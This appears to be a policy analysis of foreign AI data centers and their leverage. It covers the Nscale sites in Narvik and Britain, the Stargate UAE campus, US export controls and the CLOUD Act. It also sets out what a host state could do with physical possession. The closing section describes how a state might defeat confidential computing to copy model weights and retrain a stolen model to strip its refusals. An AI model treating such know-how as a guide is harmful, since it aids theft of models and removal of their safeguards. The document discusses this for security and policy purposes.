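Neither government is known to have given these projects a construction grant. The land at Narvik came from Aker, a private company, as part of its $285 million investment in Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Aker and Nscale were each to commit about $500 million to the first 20 MW, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway*.

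Norwegian public money arrived only after Microsoft had taken OpenAI's half. In May 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $790 million loan for the site from five lenders, including Export Finance Norway, the state's export-credit agency. The lenders could provide the same amount again for a further 115 MW, but they haven't committed to it. The agency's share of the loan isn't public. Since Nscale will probably need Microsoft's rent to repay the loan, the Norwegian state now has a financial reason to want Microsoft to stay. In the earlier bargaining model, this increases the host's loss if the tenant leaves.

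Norway's most valuable contribution was probably access to the grid. The developers secured power at Narvik before Statnett stopped taking new reservations from data centers in November 2026. Statnett reserves capacity for the developer, not the tenant, so OpenAI's failure to sign presumably did not free any electricity for factories waiting for grid capacity. Nscale offered the same megawatts to Microsoft. It has also applied for 140 MW at another site in the same municipality.

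In Britain, the government designated an AI Growth Zone in the north-east. Most of a zone's benefits have value only once somebody builds a data center, so Britain probably lost little money when OpenAI paused, but it lost credibility because ministers had presented the project as a major investment. At Loughton, the grid connection Nscale needed wasn't available when Microsoft wanted the chips.

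### Energy prices, grid delays and OpenAI's finances

Four explanations seem plausible, but none of them fits every case:

| Explanation | OpenAI at Narvik | OpenAI and Stargate UK | Microsoft at Loughton |
|---|---|---|---|
| High energy prices | Unlikely, since power there is cheap | Partly | Not the reported reason |
| Grid delay | No sign of it | Unclear, as nobody had applied to build | Yes |
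| OpenAI limiting its spending | Likely | Likely | Does not apply |
| OpenAI's existing commitment to Microsoft | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Possible | Does not apply |

OpenAI's complaint about British energy was reasonable. The war with Iran was pushing prices up, and The National reports that the International Monetary Fund considered Britain particularly exposed because it relies on gas for electricity. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the electricity price adds a lifetime cost equal to about an eighth of the cost of building an American site, as implied by Epoch AI's estimates. That could make a company choose another country, but a company that badly needed the chips might still pay it.

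Energy prices don't explain why OpenAI also failed to sign at Narvik, since it had praised the area's "low-cost energy" when it announced the project. ITPro asked whether similar concerns applied in Norway, and OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI's other stated reason, regulation, is less convincing. Computer Weekly links this reason to a dispute over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In late March 2026, the British government took an interim position that barred open access to such work for training. But OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a way to run its models locally, which a rule about training data wouldn't prevent. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory argument "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems.

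OpenAI's spending plans fit the timing better. It paused Stargate UK while reining in spending before an expected stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that its infrastructure plans had shrunk from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. The two figures may cover different periods.

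OpenAI was also cutting back in America. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the two companies abandoned a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, in early March after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Texan, British and Norwegian changes all became public in under six weeks. OpenAI seems to have become more selective about where it spends money, even though it had just raised $122 billion.

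Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, suggested another possible motive to Computer Weekly, that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support. There is no public sign that it got any. The timing of OpenAI's return would help test these explanations. If energy was the main problem, the company should resume the project once British energy prices fall, but cheaper electricity alone wouldn't be enough if it was mainly limiting its spending.

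OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is probably the main reason it dropped Nscale as its landlord at Narvik without giving up on Norway. In October 2025, after announcing both the Norwegian and the British projects, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. If it rented $1 billion of computing from Nscale, it would still owe Microsoft the full $250 billion, whereas renting the same computing through Microsoft would count toward that total. An OpenAI spokesperson gave essentially this reason, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

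The same reasoning might apply in Britain, though OpenAI hasn't said so. Microsoft pledged $30 billion there in September 2025, partly to expand AI infrastructure.

The grid delay is enough to explain Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton. Processors delivered in early 2027 could be near the end of their useful lives before the site had power. Nscale could have ordered newer chips later, but Microsoft would still have had to wait several years for computing it wanted in 2027. Microsoft's decision in Texas makes it worth considering that the company may also have wanted to reduce its business with Nscale, and that the delay gave it a convenient reason.

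### Microsoft's decision in Texas

Microsoft has a contract for about 240 MW at a campus Nscale is building in Texas. It declined an option on another 700 MW, fourteen times the capacity planned for Loughton, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). The news came out in November 2026, but Reuters' source said Microsoft had decided months before Nscale filed to go public in September. The decision therefore came before Microsoft left Loughton. The Financial Times estimated that the option might have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale.

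Microsoft turned down far more capacity in Texas than it gave up at Loughton, in Essex, even though the Texas site involved no foreign government, British electricity prices or London grid problem. It had also expanded in Norway that April. The host country is therefore a poor guide to Microsoft's choices, and the Loughton decision does not by itself show that the company had lost interest in Britain or in building abroad.

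The comparison is limited because Microsoft had no obligation to use the option, and its existing Texas contract continues. Its choice therefore resembles OpenAI's failure to sign at Narvik more than its own exit from Loughton. Microsoft's reasons for declining aren't public. A lab that chooses Texas over Norway also still has to deal with a local government. EconoTimes reports that the governor-elect of Texas promised in November to halt data center approvals until the legislature had met. That promise came too late to explain Microsoft's decision.

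### How easily a landlord can find another tenant

Good sites appear to be scarce. By the time the failed Narvik talks became public, Nscale already had another customer for the capacity that OpenAI didn't take. Google and Microsoft had both been in talks for the West Virginia capacity that Anthropic eventually leased (Capelouto, 2026, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*). When OpenAI and Oracle dropped the expansion at Abilene, Meta considered taking it.

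But demand was weaker in some places. In early November, Nscale was still discussing the 700 MW in Texas with several large customers, months after Microsoft declined it. No replacement tenant has been named for Loughton or Cobalt Park.

Narvik and Loughton are unusually comparable because they had the same landlord and the same tenant, Microsoft, which committed to both in September 2025. A year later, Microsoft had added more than 30,000 chips at Narvik, which had secure power, and it soon left Loughton, which didn't. Companies apparently compete for sites that can deliver electricity soon, so a government that can offer one has bargaining power, as Norway did at Narvik but Britain did not at Loughton.

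Still, Narvik is weaker evidence of scarcity than it first appears. Microsoft already had about half of the site, so Nscale didn't need to attract a new company. Some of the demand may also still come from OpenAI. If OpenAI uses the chips through Microsoft, it will occupy much of the same space under a different contract. Nscale might well have found a company unconnected to OpenAI to take the capacity on similar terms, and that would have been stronger evidence.

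These cases also don't show what a lab would lose by leaving a working data center. OpenAI had no lease to break at either site, and Microsoft left Loughton before its chips arrived. Both companies could keep serving customers from other sites. A lab with thousands of chips running at Narvik and no equivalent capacity free elsewhere would be in a much weaker position.

The change at Narvik also made the site more dependent on Microsoft. If Microsoft left, Nscale would have to find tenants for nearly all of the 230 MW, instead of the half OpenAI had wanted. That gives Microsoft more influence over Nscale, at least until another customer is ready to move in.

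Norway had little control over this. Nscale announced Microsoft's expansion without mentioning any approval from the Norwegian government, and no known condition on the site's grid capacity required one. If Norway had tied that capacity to a particular tenant, or to a reserved share for Norwegian users, Nscale would have had to negotiate with the government before giving OpenAI's half to Microsoft.

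## How far United States law reaches chips and models abroad

American officials can affect who rents a data center in Norway, although Norway had no say when Nscale gave OpenAI's half of the Narvik site to Microsoft. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a license when a data center uses advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China. Nscale, a British company, plans to serve the Chinese company ByteDance at Glomfjord, Norway, and will probably need a US license to do so.

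The Export Administration Regulations reach abroad because they cover American goods wherever they are, along with many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. They cover Nvidia's accelerators even though most of the chips are made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations and decides on licenses.

### How an export license works

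The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a company that assembles servers, or a cloud company equipping its own site, applies for the license. The application lists the product, the quantity, the "ultimate consignee" that will receive the product, and the end users. In export law, an end user is whoever abroad receives and ultimately uses the goods, so a lab that only logs in from San Francisco may not count as one. BIS can refuse the application or approve it, with or without conditions.

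The conditions on the Gulf licenses are mostly secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the conditions on his company's licenses as "very stringent cyber security, physical security and other security requirements", according to TweakTown. What BIS can demand is clearer from a January 2026 Federal Register rule on selling certain chips to China. The recipient must check its customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. G42 has its own compliance system, the "Regulated Technology Environment", which US officials approved, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

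BIS keeps some authority over chips after they are delivered. Sending them to another country is a "reexport", and passing them to another company in the same country is a "transfer". Either can require a new license, so a landlord that loses its tenant may need US permission before it hands the machines to the next tenant.

The regulations also forbid anyone to use or service a product while knowing that someone exported it illegally. This could affect a working data center. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate. It then told "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance didn't oblige them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice", so BIS evidently thinks it could withdraw that permission.

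Replacement servers and some software updates are exports too. If BIS blocked them, the installed chips would keep running on their existing software, but the site would lose capacity as parts failed. BIS can impose a license requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation by sending it an "is informed" letter, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

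A letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works because the company that receives it wants to avoid penalties and keep doing business with Americans. The letter does not physically switch off any chips. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft would almost certainly obey, and G42 has good reason to as long as it wants more chips.

### The UAE agreement and the approvals that followed

The official account of the May 2025 agreement covers the Abu Dhabi campus and who may use it, and includes a UAE promise of "stringent measures" to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to anyone the US hasn't approved. The best-known terms come from press reports and analysts: an import quota of 500,000 chips a year, a 20% share for G42, and an Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China. The public rule that has governed these shipments since July 2026 includes none of these three terms.

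The approvals themselves are better documented:

| Date | Recipient | What the US approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft | Chips equal to about 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Chips equal to about 60,400 more A100s |
| October 2025 | American operators | Nvidia exports worth tens of billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | G42 | Chips equal to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
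| July 2026 | The Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US companies | Advanced AI chips without a license |

The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft's September licenses covered more than 60,000 chips, but the actual number could be much smaller. TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs on their way to the UAE* gives the figure as 60,400 A100s but adds that they include Nvidia's newest processors. Because the A100 dates from 2020, this makes sense only if it is being used as a unit of computing power. A GB300 has about eight times the peak speed of an A100, so Microsoft could ship roughly 7,500 GB300s.

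The October approvals went only to American companies with data centers in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 got its own approval six weeks later, on the same day as the Saudi company Humain. Each was allowed 35,000 processors, according to Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. G42's processors are about a third of its reported share for one year and would need around 70 MW of IT power, based on Epoch AI's projections for Abu Dhabi.

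In July 2026, BIS largely stopped reviewing shipments to the UAE one by one and began approving recipients instead. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the license requirement for the UAE but exempts recipients on a list. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies are also exempt, but state-owned corporations are not. Since G42, Oracle and OpenAI are on the list, they can fill the first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi without applying for a license, unless another restriction applies.

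The exemption holds only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. Anthropic was not on it in late August, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). G42 would therefore need to check the rules carefully before buying chips for a building it meant to lease to Anthropic. Other companies can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

G42's place on the list is temporary because its approval, like Core42's, expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The agency wrote that the two would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. (Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as 10 April, but the regulation has 6 April.) BIS didn't explain whether an American subsidiary, a new headquarters or American owners would be enough. If G42,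 the UAE's national AI company, met the condition by moving its headquarters to the United States, the landlord in Abu Dhabi would itself come under American jurisdiction, and it would be much harder to describe the campus as Emirati-owned in any useful sense.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, the United States planned to control the spread of AI chips with one global system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule that January, days before leaving office. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and for companies that met security standards. Most of the requirements were to start on 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

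The rule also limited how much computing an American company with the rule's most favorable status could place abroad. The company had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the US and a group of 18 allies, and the 7% limit described earlier applied to each country outside that group. Norway and Britain were among the allies, but the UAE and Malaysia were not. A company would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide to put one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and probably no company had that much.

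The same rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A lab would have needed permission or an exception to store such a model at a foreign site.

BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Changing the regulations took much longer. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) found no replacement more than a year later. Commerce had drafted another global permit requirement but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that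 BIS should have submitted to Congress.

As late as July 2026, the regulations still required a license to send large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to Malaysia, but BIS chose not to apply the requirement. A Malaysian lawyer who read only the regulations would have misjudged what a landlord could import. The next administration could have resumed enforcing the requirement without writing a new rule.

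### The rules in force in December 2026

The November 2026 rule largely ended this confusion by restoring the older system, in which the need for a license depends on the country. It also added five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes in detail. For the host countries discussed here, the position is roughly this:

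| Destination | Is a license needed for advanced accelerators? |
|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, unless the recipient and all end users are on the approved list |
| Malaysia | Yes, unless a qualifying recipient or end user has its headquarters in the US |
| Norway and Britain | No |
| Any of these, for a Chinese-headquartered company | Yes, including when the company only rents significant computing remotely |

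The Malaysian entry affects OpenAI directly. The new requirement came two months after OpenAI signed with Firmus, an Australian landlord. If Firmus buys the chips, the recipient is an Australian company, and the exemption may depend on whether OpenAI counts as an end user. If OpenAI doesn't count, Firmus can apply for a license, but it now faces a risk that it didn't have when it signed.

The US government has less control over ordinary chip shipments to Norway and Britain than discussion of licenses suggests. Nobody needs its approval to send Nvidia's processors to Narvik for Microsoft, so it currently has no license to revoke. It could require one later, and it has other ways to influence Microsoft.

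#### Remote access

Before November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could still use them by renting time in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that the new rule closes. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has restricted what a data center may use the chips for, which lets it regulate the operator without having to argue that remote access is an export. Some reports say, less precisely, that BIS now treats remote access itself as an export.

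Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off the affected customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which relays an analysis by the research firm of that name. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled because of the change. If Glomfjord is among the affected sites, Nscale has less freedom to choose its tenants than its contracts imply.

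The rule probably binds the approved companies in the UAE too. BIS usually puts restrictions on use in part 744 of its regulations, and the July exemption explicitly leaves part 744 in force. G42 would therefore probably need a license to rent a large block of chips to a Chinese company, even though it can import them without one.

#### Location checks

No law yet requires accelerators to report their location. The Chip Security Act would require some way to verify that location, but in early December 2026 the act was still one of several chip bills that lawmakers hoped to add to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

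The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. For the signals, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

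Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, that it could build chip tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. Commerce would have up to a year to act, and inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest operator might have time to prepare for them.

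Location checks would help most against smuggling. They would do little in a dispute between a host and a tenant, because a chip in Abu Dhabi would pass every check even if someone other than the tenant were using it.

### Control over models

No general US law requires a license to release an AI model, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the country has a licensing system in practice. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licenses, but days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market.

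The letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Anthropic says the department ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government said it was concerned that someone had got past Fable's safeguards and could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities found in the test were minor and that other public models could find them too.

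Officials then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations and let foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later the department lifted the remaining restrictions, and both models were available again on 1 July.

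The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules cover "technology", and a model's weights fit that description fairly well, but when people use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the lab's servers. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model from abroad counts as an export. The House of Representatives seems to have shared this doubt, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the control-list category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule and disappeared with it.

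These objections didn't help anyone who needed the models that June. Anthropic complied within hours, and the episode ended in less than three weeks, well before a court was likely to settle the question.

A foreign data center may strengthen the US government's case for applying export controls. When a British ministry uses a model in Texas, only text crosses the border. If OpenAI stores the model in Abu Dhabi or Narvik, the weights have gone abroad, which is much closer to what export law was written for. Weights are no longer on the control list, but an "is informed" letter could still require a license for a particular model. Local hosting could therefore increase a government's reliance on the United States, even though governments often want it in order to reduce that reliance.

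If OpenAI received a similar letter on a Friday evening, a UAE hospital system running on its newest model in the Abu Dhabi data center would probably lose the model by Saturday. The chips would still have power and cooling, and the staff could switch to an older or open model if someone had prepared one. The UAE's place on the list of approved chip buyers wouldn't help, because the list covers only hardware. Allies had no automatic protection in June either. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also affected cyber defenders from America's international partners.

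The order could also have affected training. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, and a lab that had to keep them away from its best model would struggle to improve it or build the next one. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Washington can therefore interrupt a lab's work at every site at once, which no host country can do. The order also complicates the view that control stays with "the tenant and its government", because the two were on opposite sides in June 2026.

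### Data held abroad and the CLOUD Act

A separate law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, deals with customers' data. It settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is in another country. Microsoft at Narvik and Oracle in Abu Dhabi are plainly the kind of company Congress had in mind.

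Under the CLOUD Act, an American court can reach a foreign ministry's records even when they are stored in the ministry's own country, if the provider holding them is subject to US jurisdiction. Investigators still need a legal order, and to get the contents of messages they normally have to show a judge probable cause to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime. A provider can also ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The Act sets out a specific procedure for such requests if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain has had since 2022.

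The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt the data they store. If a hospital encrypts the archives it stores with Microsoft and keeps the keys, Microsoft may have nothing readable to hand over. Encryption offers less protection with AI services, because the model normally has to process a patient's notes in readable form to summarize them. How much is exposed then depends on how long the provider keeps the text.

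The CLOUD Act gives investigators a way to obtain data. It doesn't affect who directs a training run, and investigators can't use it to shut down a site or stop a lab from offering a model.

### How much the controls can achieve

Export controls give the United States the most leverage while a country is still waiting for its chips. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is 4% of the planned campus, so the UAE would lose a great deal if shipments stopped now. Once the campus was full, it would lose only the replacements, and the machines already there would remain useful for several years. A government that had already decided to break with Washington would have little reason to care about losing future shipments.

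American enforcement has also failed on a large scale. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is 1.5 times the power of Stargate UAE. Smuggled servers are easier to hide than a campus visible to satellites, and G42 has far more to lose than a small trading company. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that a company will comply with a license condition merely because it agreed to it.

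US policy also changes quickly. In under two years, the government announced a worldwide license requirement, stopped enforcing it, drafted another and dropped it, exempted the UAE's main buyers, and tightened the rules for Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced the November rule with the unusual explanation that it had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Given how long a data center takes to build and how long its chips last, a host is likely to face several such changes.

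The UAE's exemption is just as easy to reverse. BIS issued it without asking for public comment, under a law that excuses export rules from the usual procedure, and it took effect on 10 July, four days before publication. Officials could remove G42 from the list in the same way.

Using these powers, however, can undermine Washington's efforts to export American AI. After the order to Anthropic, a technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the government could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The administration was promoting those exports at the time, with faster license reviews for selected companies. Every shutdown makes foreign customers more likely to keep a Chinese or open model in reserve, and those that do have less to fear from later shutdowns.

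Hosts can also bargain over the rules. After the long wait for G42's first chips, the UAE obtained an exemption that no other Middle Eastern country has, including Israel and Saudi Arabia. It had lobbied for the change for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). This is good evidence that a host can change American policy, but weaker evidence that data centers gave it that power. No tenant had a chip running at Stargate UAE when the exemption came. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership and Emirati support during the war with Iran, and also notes that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure.

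If BIS extends G42's approval past the 6 April 2027 deadline even though the company remains Emirati, the UAE will have shown that it can get the US government to waive a written condition. If G42 instead reorganizes as an American company to keep its access to chips, the United States will have gained legal authority over the data centers' landlord as well as their tenants.

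## What a host country can do with physical possession

US rules determine which companies may receive chips in Abu Dhabi, but once the chips arrive, they are in buildings that Emirati police can enter. A host government can use this physical access in several ways, each with different benefits and drawbacks.

| Act | Power over training | How long the gain lasts | Main cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
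| Cutting the power | Stops the work | Until the lab resumes elsewhere | Lost rent, and more cautious tenants |
| Keeping staff out | Stops the work slowly | Until the staff return | A site that gradually breaks down |
| Giving orders to the landlord | Stops the work | As long as the landlord obeys | The landlord's contract and reputation |
| Seizing the machines | Stops the tenant's work and lets the host direct its own | A few years, with falling capacity | Future chips and tenants |
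| Copying the weights | Keeps a model | Permanently, though the model ages | Little if nobody notices, a great deal if someone does |

### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a site from the grid takes minutes, but the site may then switch to batteries and generators, so a government that wants to stop the chips has to deal with those too.

In March 2026, after an attack started a fire at one of Amazon's data centers in the UAE, the fire department shut off the power and the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. The fire department was responding to an emergency rather than trying to pressure Amazon, and it seized nothing. Still, the incident shows that local authorities can shut down an American company's data center and keep it from restarting without their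 approval.

If the host shut down the data center, a lab with spare chips elsewhere might lose only a few hours or days of training, while the host would start losing money at once. The rent in Abu Dhabi isn't public, but at the price per megawatt in Anthropic's West Virginia lease, the first 200 MW would bring in about $270 million a month, which the tenant might stop paying during the shutdown.

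Abu Dhabi would also put its own services at risk if it cut the power, because OpenAI could respond by withdrawing access to its models. Abu Dhabi's government has begun using those models to check permit applications against its regulations, starting with food imports, according to The Next Web's *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (2026). Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, has signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to Emirati ministries, businesses and schools.

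A government could try something milder, such as cutting the site's electricity by a tenth and blaming a heat wave. This would be easier to deny and to reverse, but it would be a poor way to make a demand, because the lab might believe the explanation and not realize the government wanted anything.

### Keeping staff out and giving orders to the landlord

Officials can keep technicians out by closing the gates or canceling work visas, while leaving the power on. The lab's engineers can still run the chips from another country, but nobody replaces the parts that fail. If a hypothetical 1% of the working servers broke each month, about 89% would still work after a year. A large training run would be disrupted sooner than that figure implies, because one failed chip usually stops the whole job until the software can restart it without the broken machine.

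Barring maintenance staff from a data center would stop a lab only slowly, and at some sites it would mostly hurt the host's own side. At Narvik, the maintenance staff work for Nscale and Nordkraft, so barring them would put the landlord in breach of its contract. In Abu Dhabi, where American companies are supposed to operate the data centers, G42's technicians might be able to take over the repairs. The lab would then have good reason to erase everything on its servers, since strangers would be handling them.

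A government can also act through the landlord, whose staff are subject to local law. Under a bare-metal lease, the staff could do little more than switch off the servers, disconnect the network or refuse to admit the tenant. A landlord that also runs the cloud software could suspend the tenant's accounts and give the chips to another customer.

Nscale could challenge such an order in a Norwegian court. But the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so an instruction from the state might never take the form of a legal order. If G42 complied, it would risk losing its temporary approval to receive American chips without a license.

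An American operator would face conflicting orders. If Emirati officials told Oracle to hand over its administrator accounts, Oracle's local employees might fear arrest, while its executives in the United States would fear prosecution for breaking export rules. Oracle could reduce that conflict in advance by not giving the accounts to anyone in the UAE.

### Seizing the machines

Seizing the data center would give a host country more computing power than anything else it could do with physical possession. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and its figures imply a peak of about 5 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, the chips would take a week to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. At 16-bit precision, which labs often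 use for parts of training, they would take about two weeks.

A government that seized this cluster would have enough chips to train a serious model, but it might not be able to use them, at least for some months.

A host country that seized a data center would first have to get the machines working again. The lab would cancel its accounts as soon as it noticed the seizure, and the new operators would have to install their own software on tens of thousands of processors and reconfigure the network between them. Many of the tools for running clusters are free and open source, but large clusters are prone to faults, and the engineers who knew this one would have left.

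The new operators would also need something to train, since the lab's code and data might not be at the site in readable form. A host could train an open model further, which takes far less data and skill than training one from scratch. The UAE is better placed than most countries to do this because researchers in Abu Dhabi have already trained large models, including the Falcon series. Norway would probably have to recruit a team.

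Without new parts from Nvidia and the server makers, technicians would have to take working parts from some machines to repair others. The cluster would shrink while labs elsewhere installed newer chips. A seized cluster might be useful for two or three years, more for running existing models than for competing with OpenAI.

G42 probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, so the government would be seizing the tenant's right to use them rather than the hardware itself. The Emirati authorities could describe this as a lease dispute, though others would call it a seizure.

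Even governments with strong courts sometimes take control of foreign technology companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The comparison is limited because Nexperia makes simple chips and runs no AI data centers. But the Dutch government had power over the headquarters and still depended on a factory it did not control. A government that seized a data center would similarly depend on American suppliers.

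A host government would be more tempted to seize the site as it grew. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, against $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. A government that seized the first two buildings would get a fifth of that computing investment and probably lose access to the rest of the campus and the 5 GW plan. If it waited until the campus was complete, it would gain much more and put less future capacity at risk.

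Even a successful seizure would not let the host direct what OpenAI trains on its other chips.

### Copying the weights

A copy of the weights would outlast a host government's control of the chips. The lab would know immediately if the government seized the machines, but copying would be harder to detect because the data center could keep running normally. A government that copied the weights secretly might keep its tenant, its rent and its chip deliveries, so how much it can expect to lose by copying depends mostly on the chance of being caught.

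This is already a practical question in the UAE, where the permit-checking service runs on GPUs in local data centers through what The Next Web describes as OpenAI's local inference service. The weights of at least one OpenAI model must therefore be in the country. The article doesn't identify the model or the data center.

Labs encrypt stored weights and can keep the key in another country. This does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips must decrypt them to use them. Recent Nvidia accelerators offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted whenever it leaves the processor. The lab's system releases the key only after checking a signed report from the processor that shows it is running approved software.

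These measures work fairly well against a dishonest administrator or a sudden raid. If the machines lose power, the readable copy in memory disappears, and the lab can refuse to release the key again. They are less reliable against a state that has the hardware, specialists and plenty of time. Security researchers have broken several protections of this type with physical access to the machines. A determined host government might succeed too, so a lab's safest protection is choosing which models to send.

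A lab can keep its newest weights out of the host country more easily when it uses the data center for inference than when it uses it for training. OpenAI can serve Emirati ministries with last year's model and keep its newest one at home, though the ministries would get a worse product. If it trained its newest model in Abu Dhabi, the weights would be on the machines there from the first day and would become more valuable as training continued.

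A host with a stolen copy of a model could train it further, for example to remove its refusals, and so direct the development of its own version. It would not get OpenAI's later improvements, and within a year or two its copy might be worse than a model anyone could download.

### Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf

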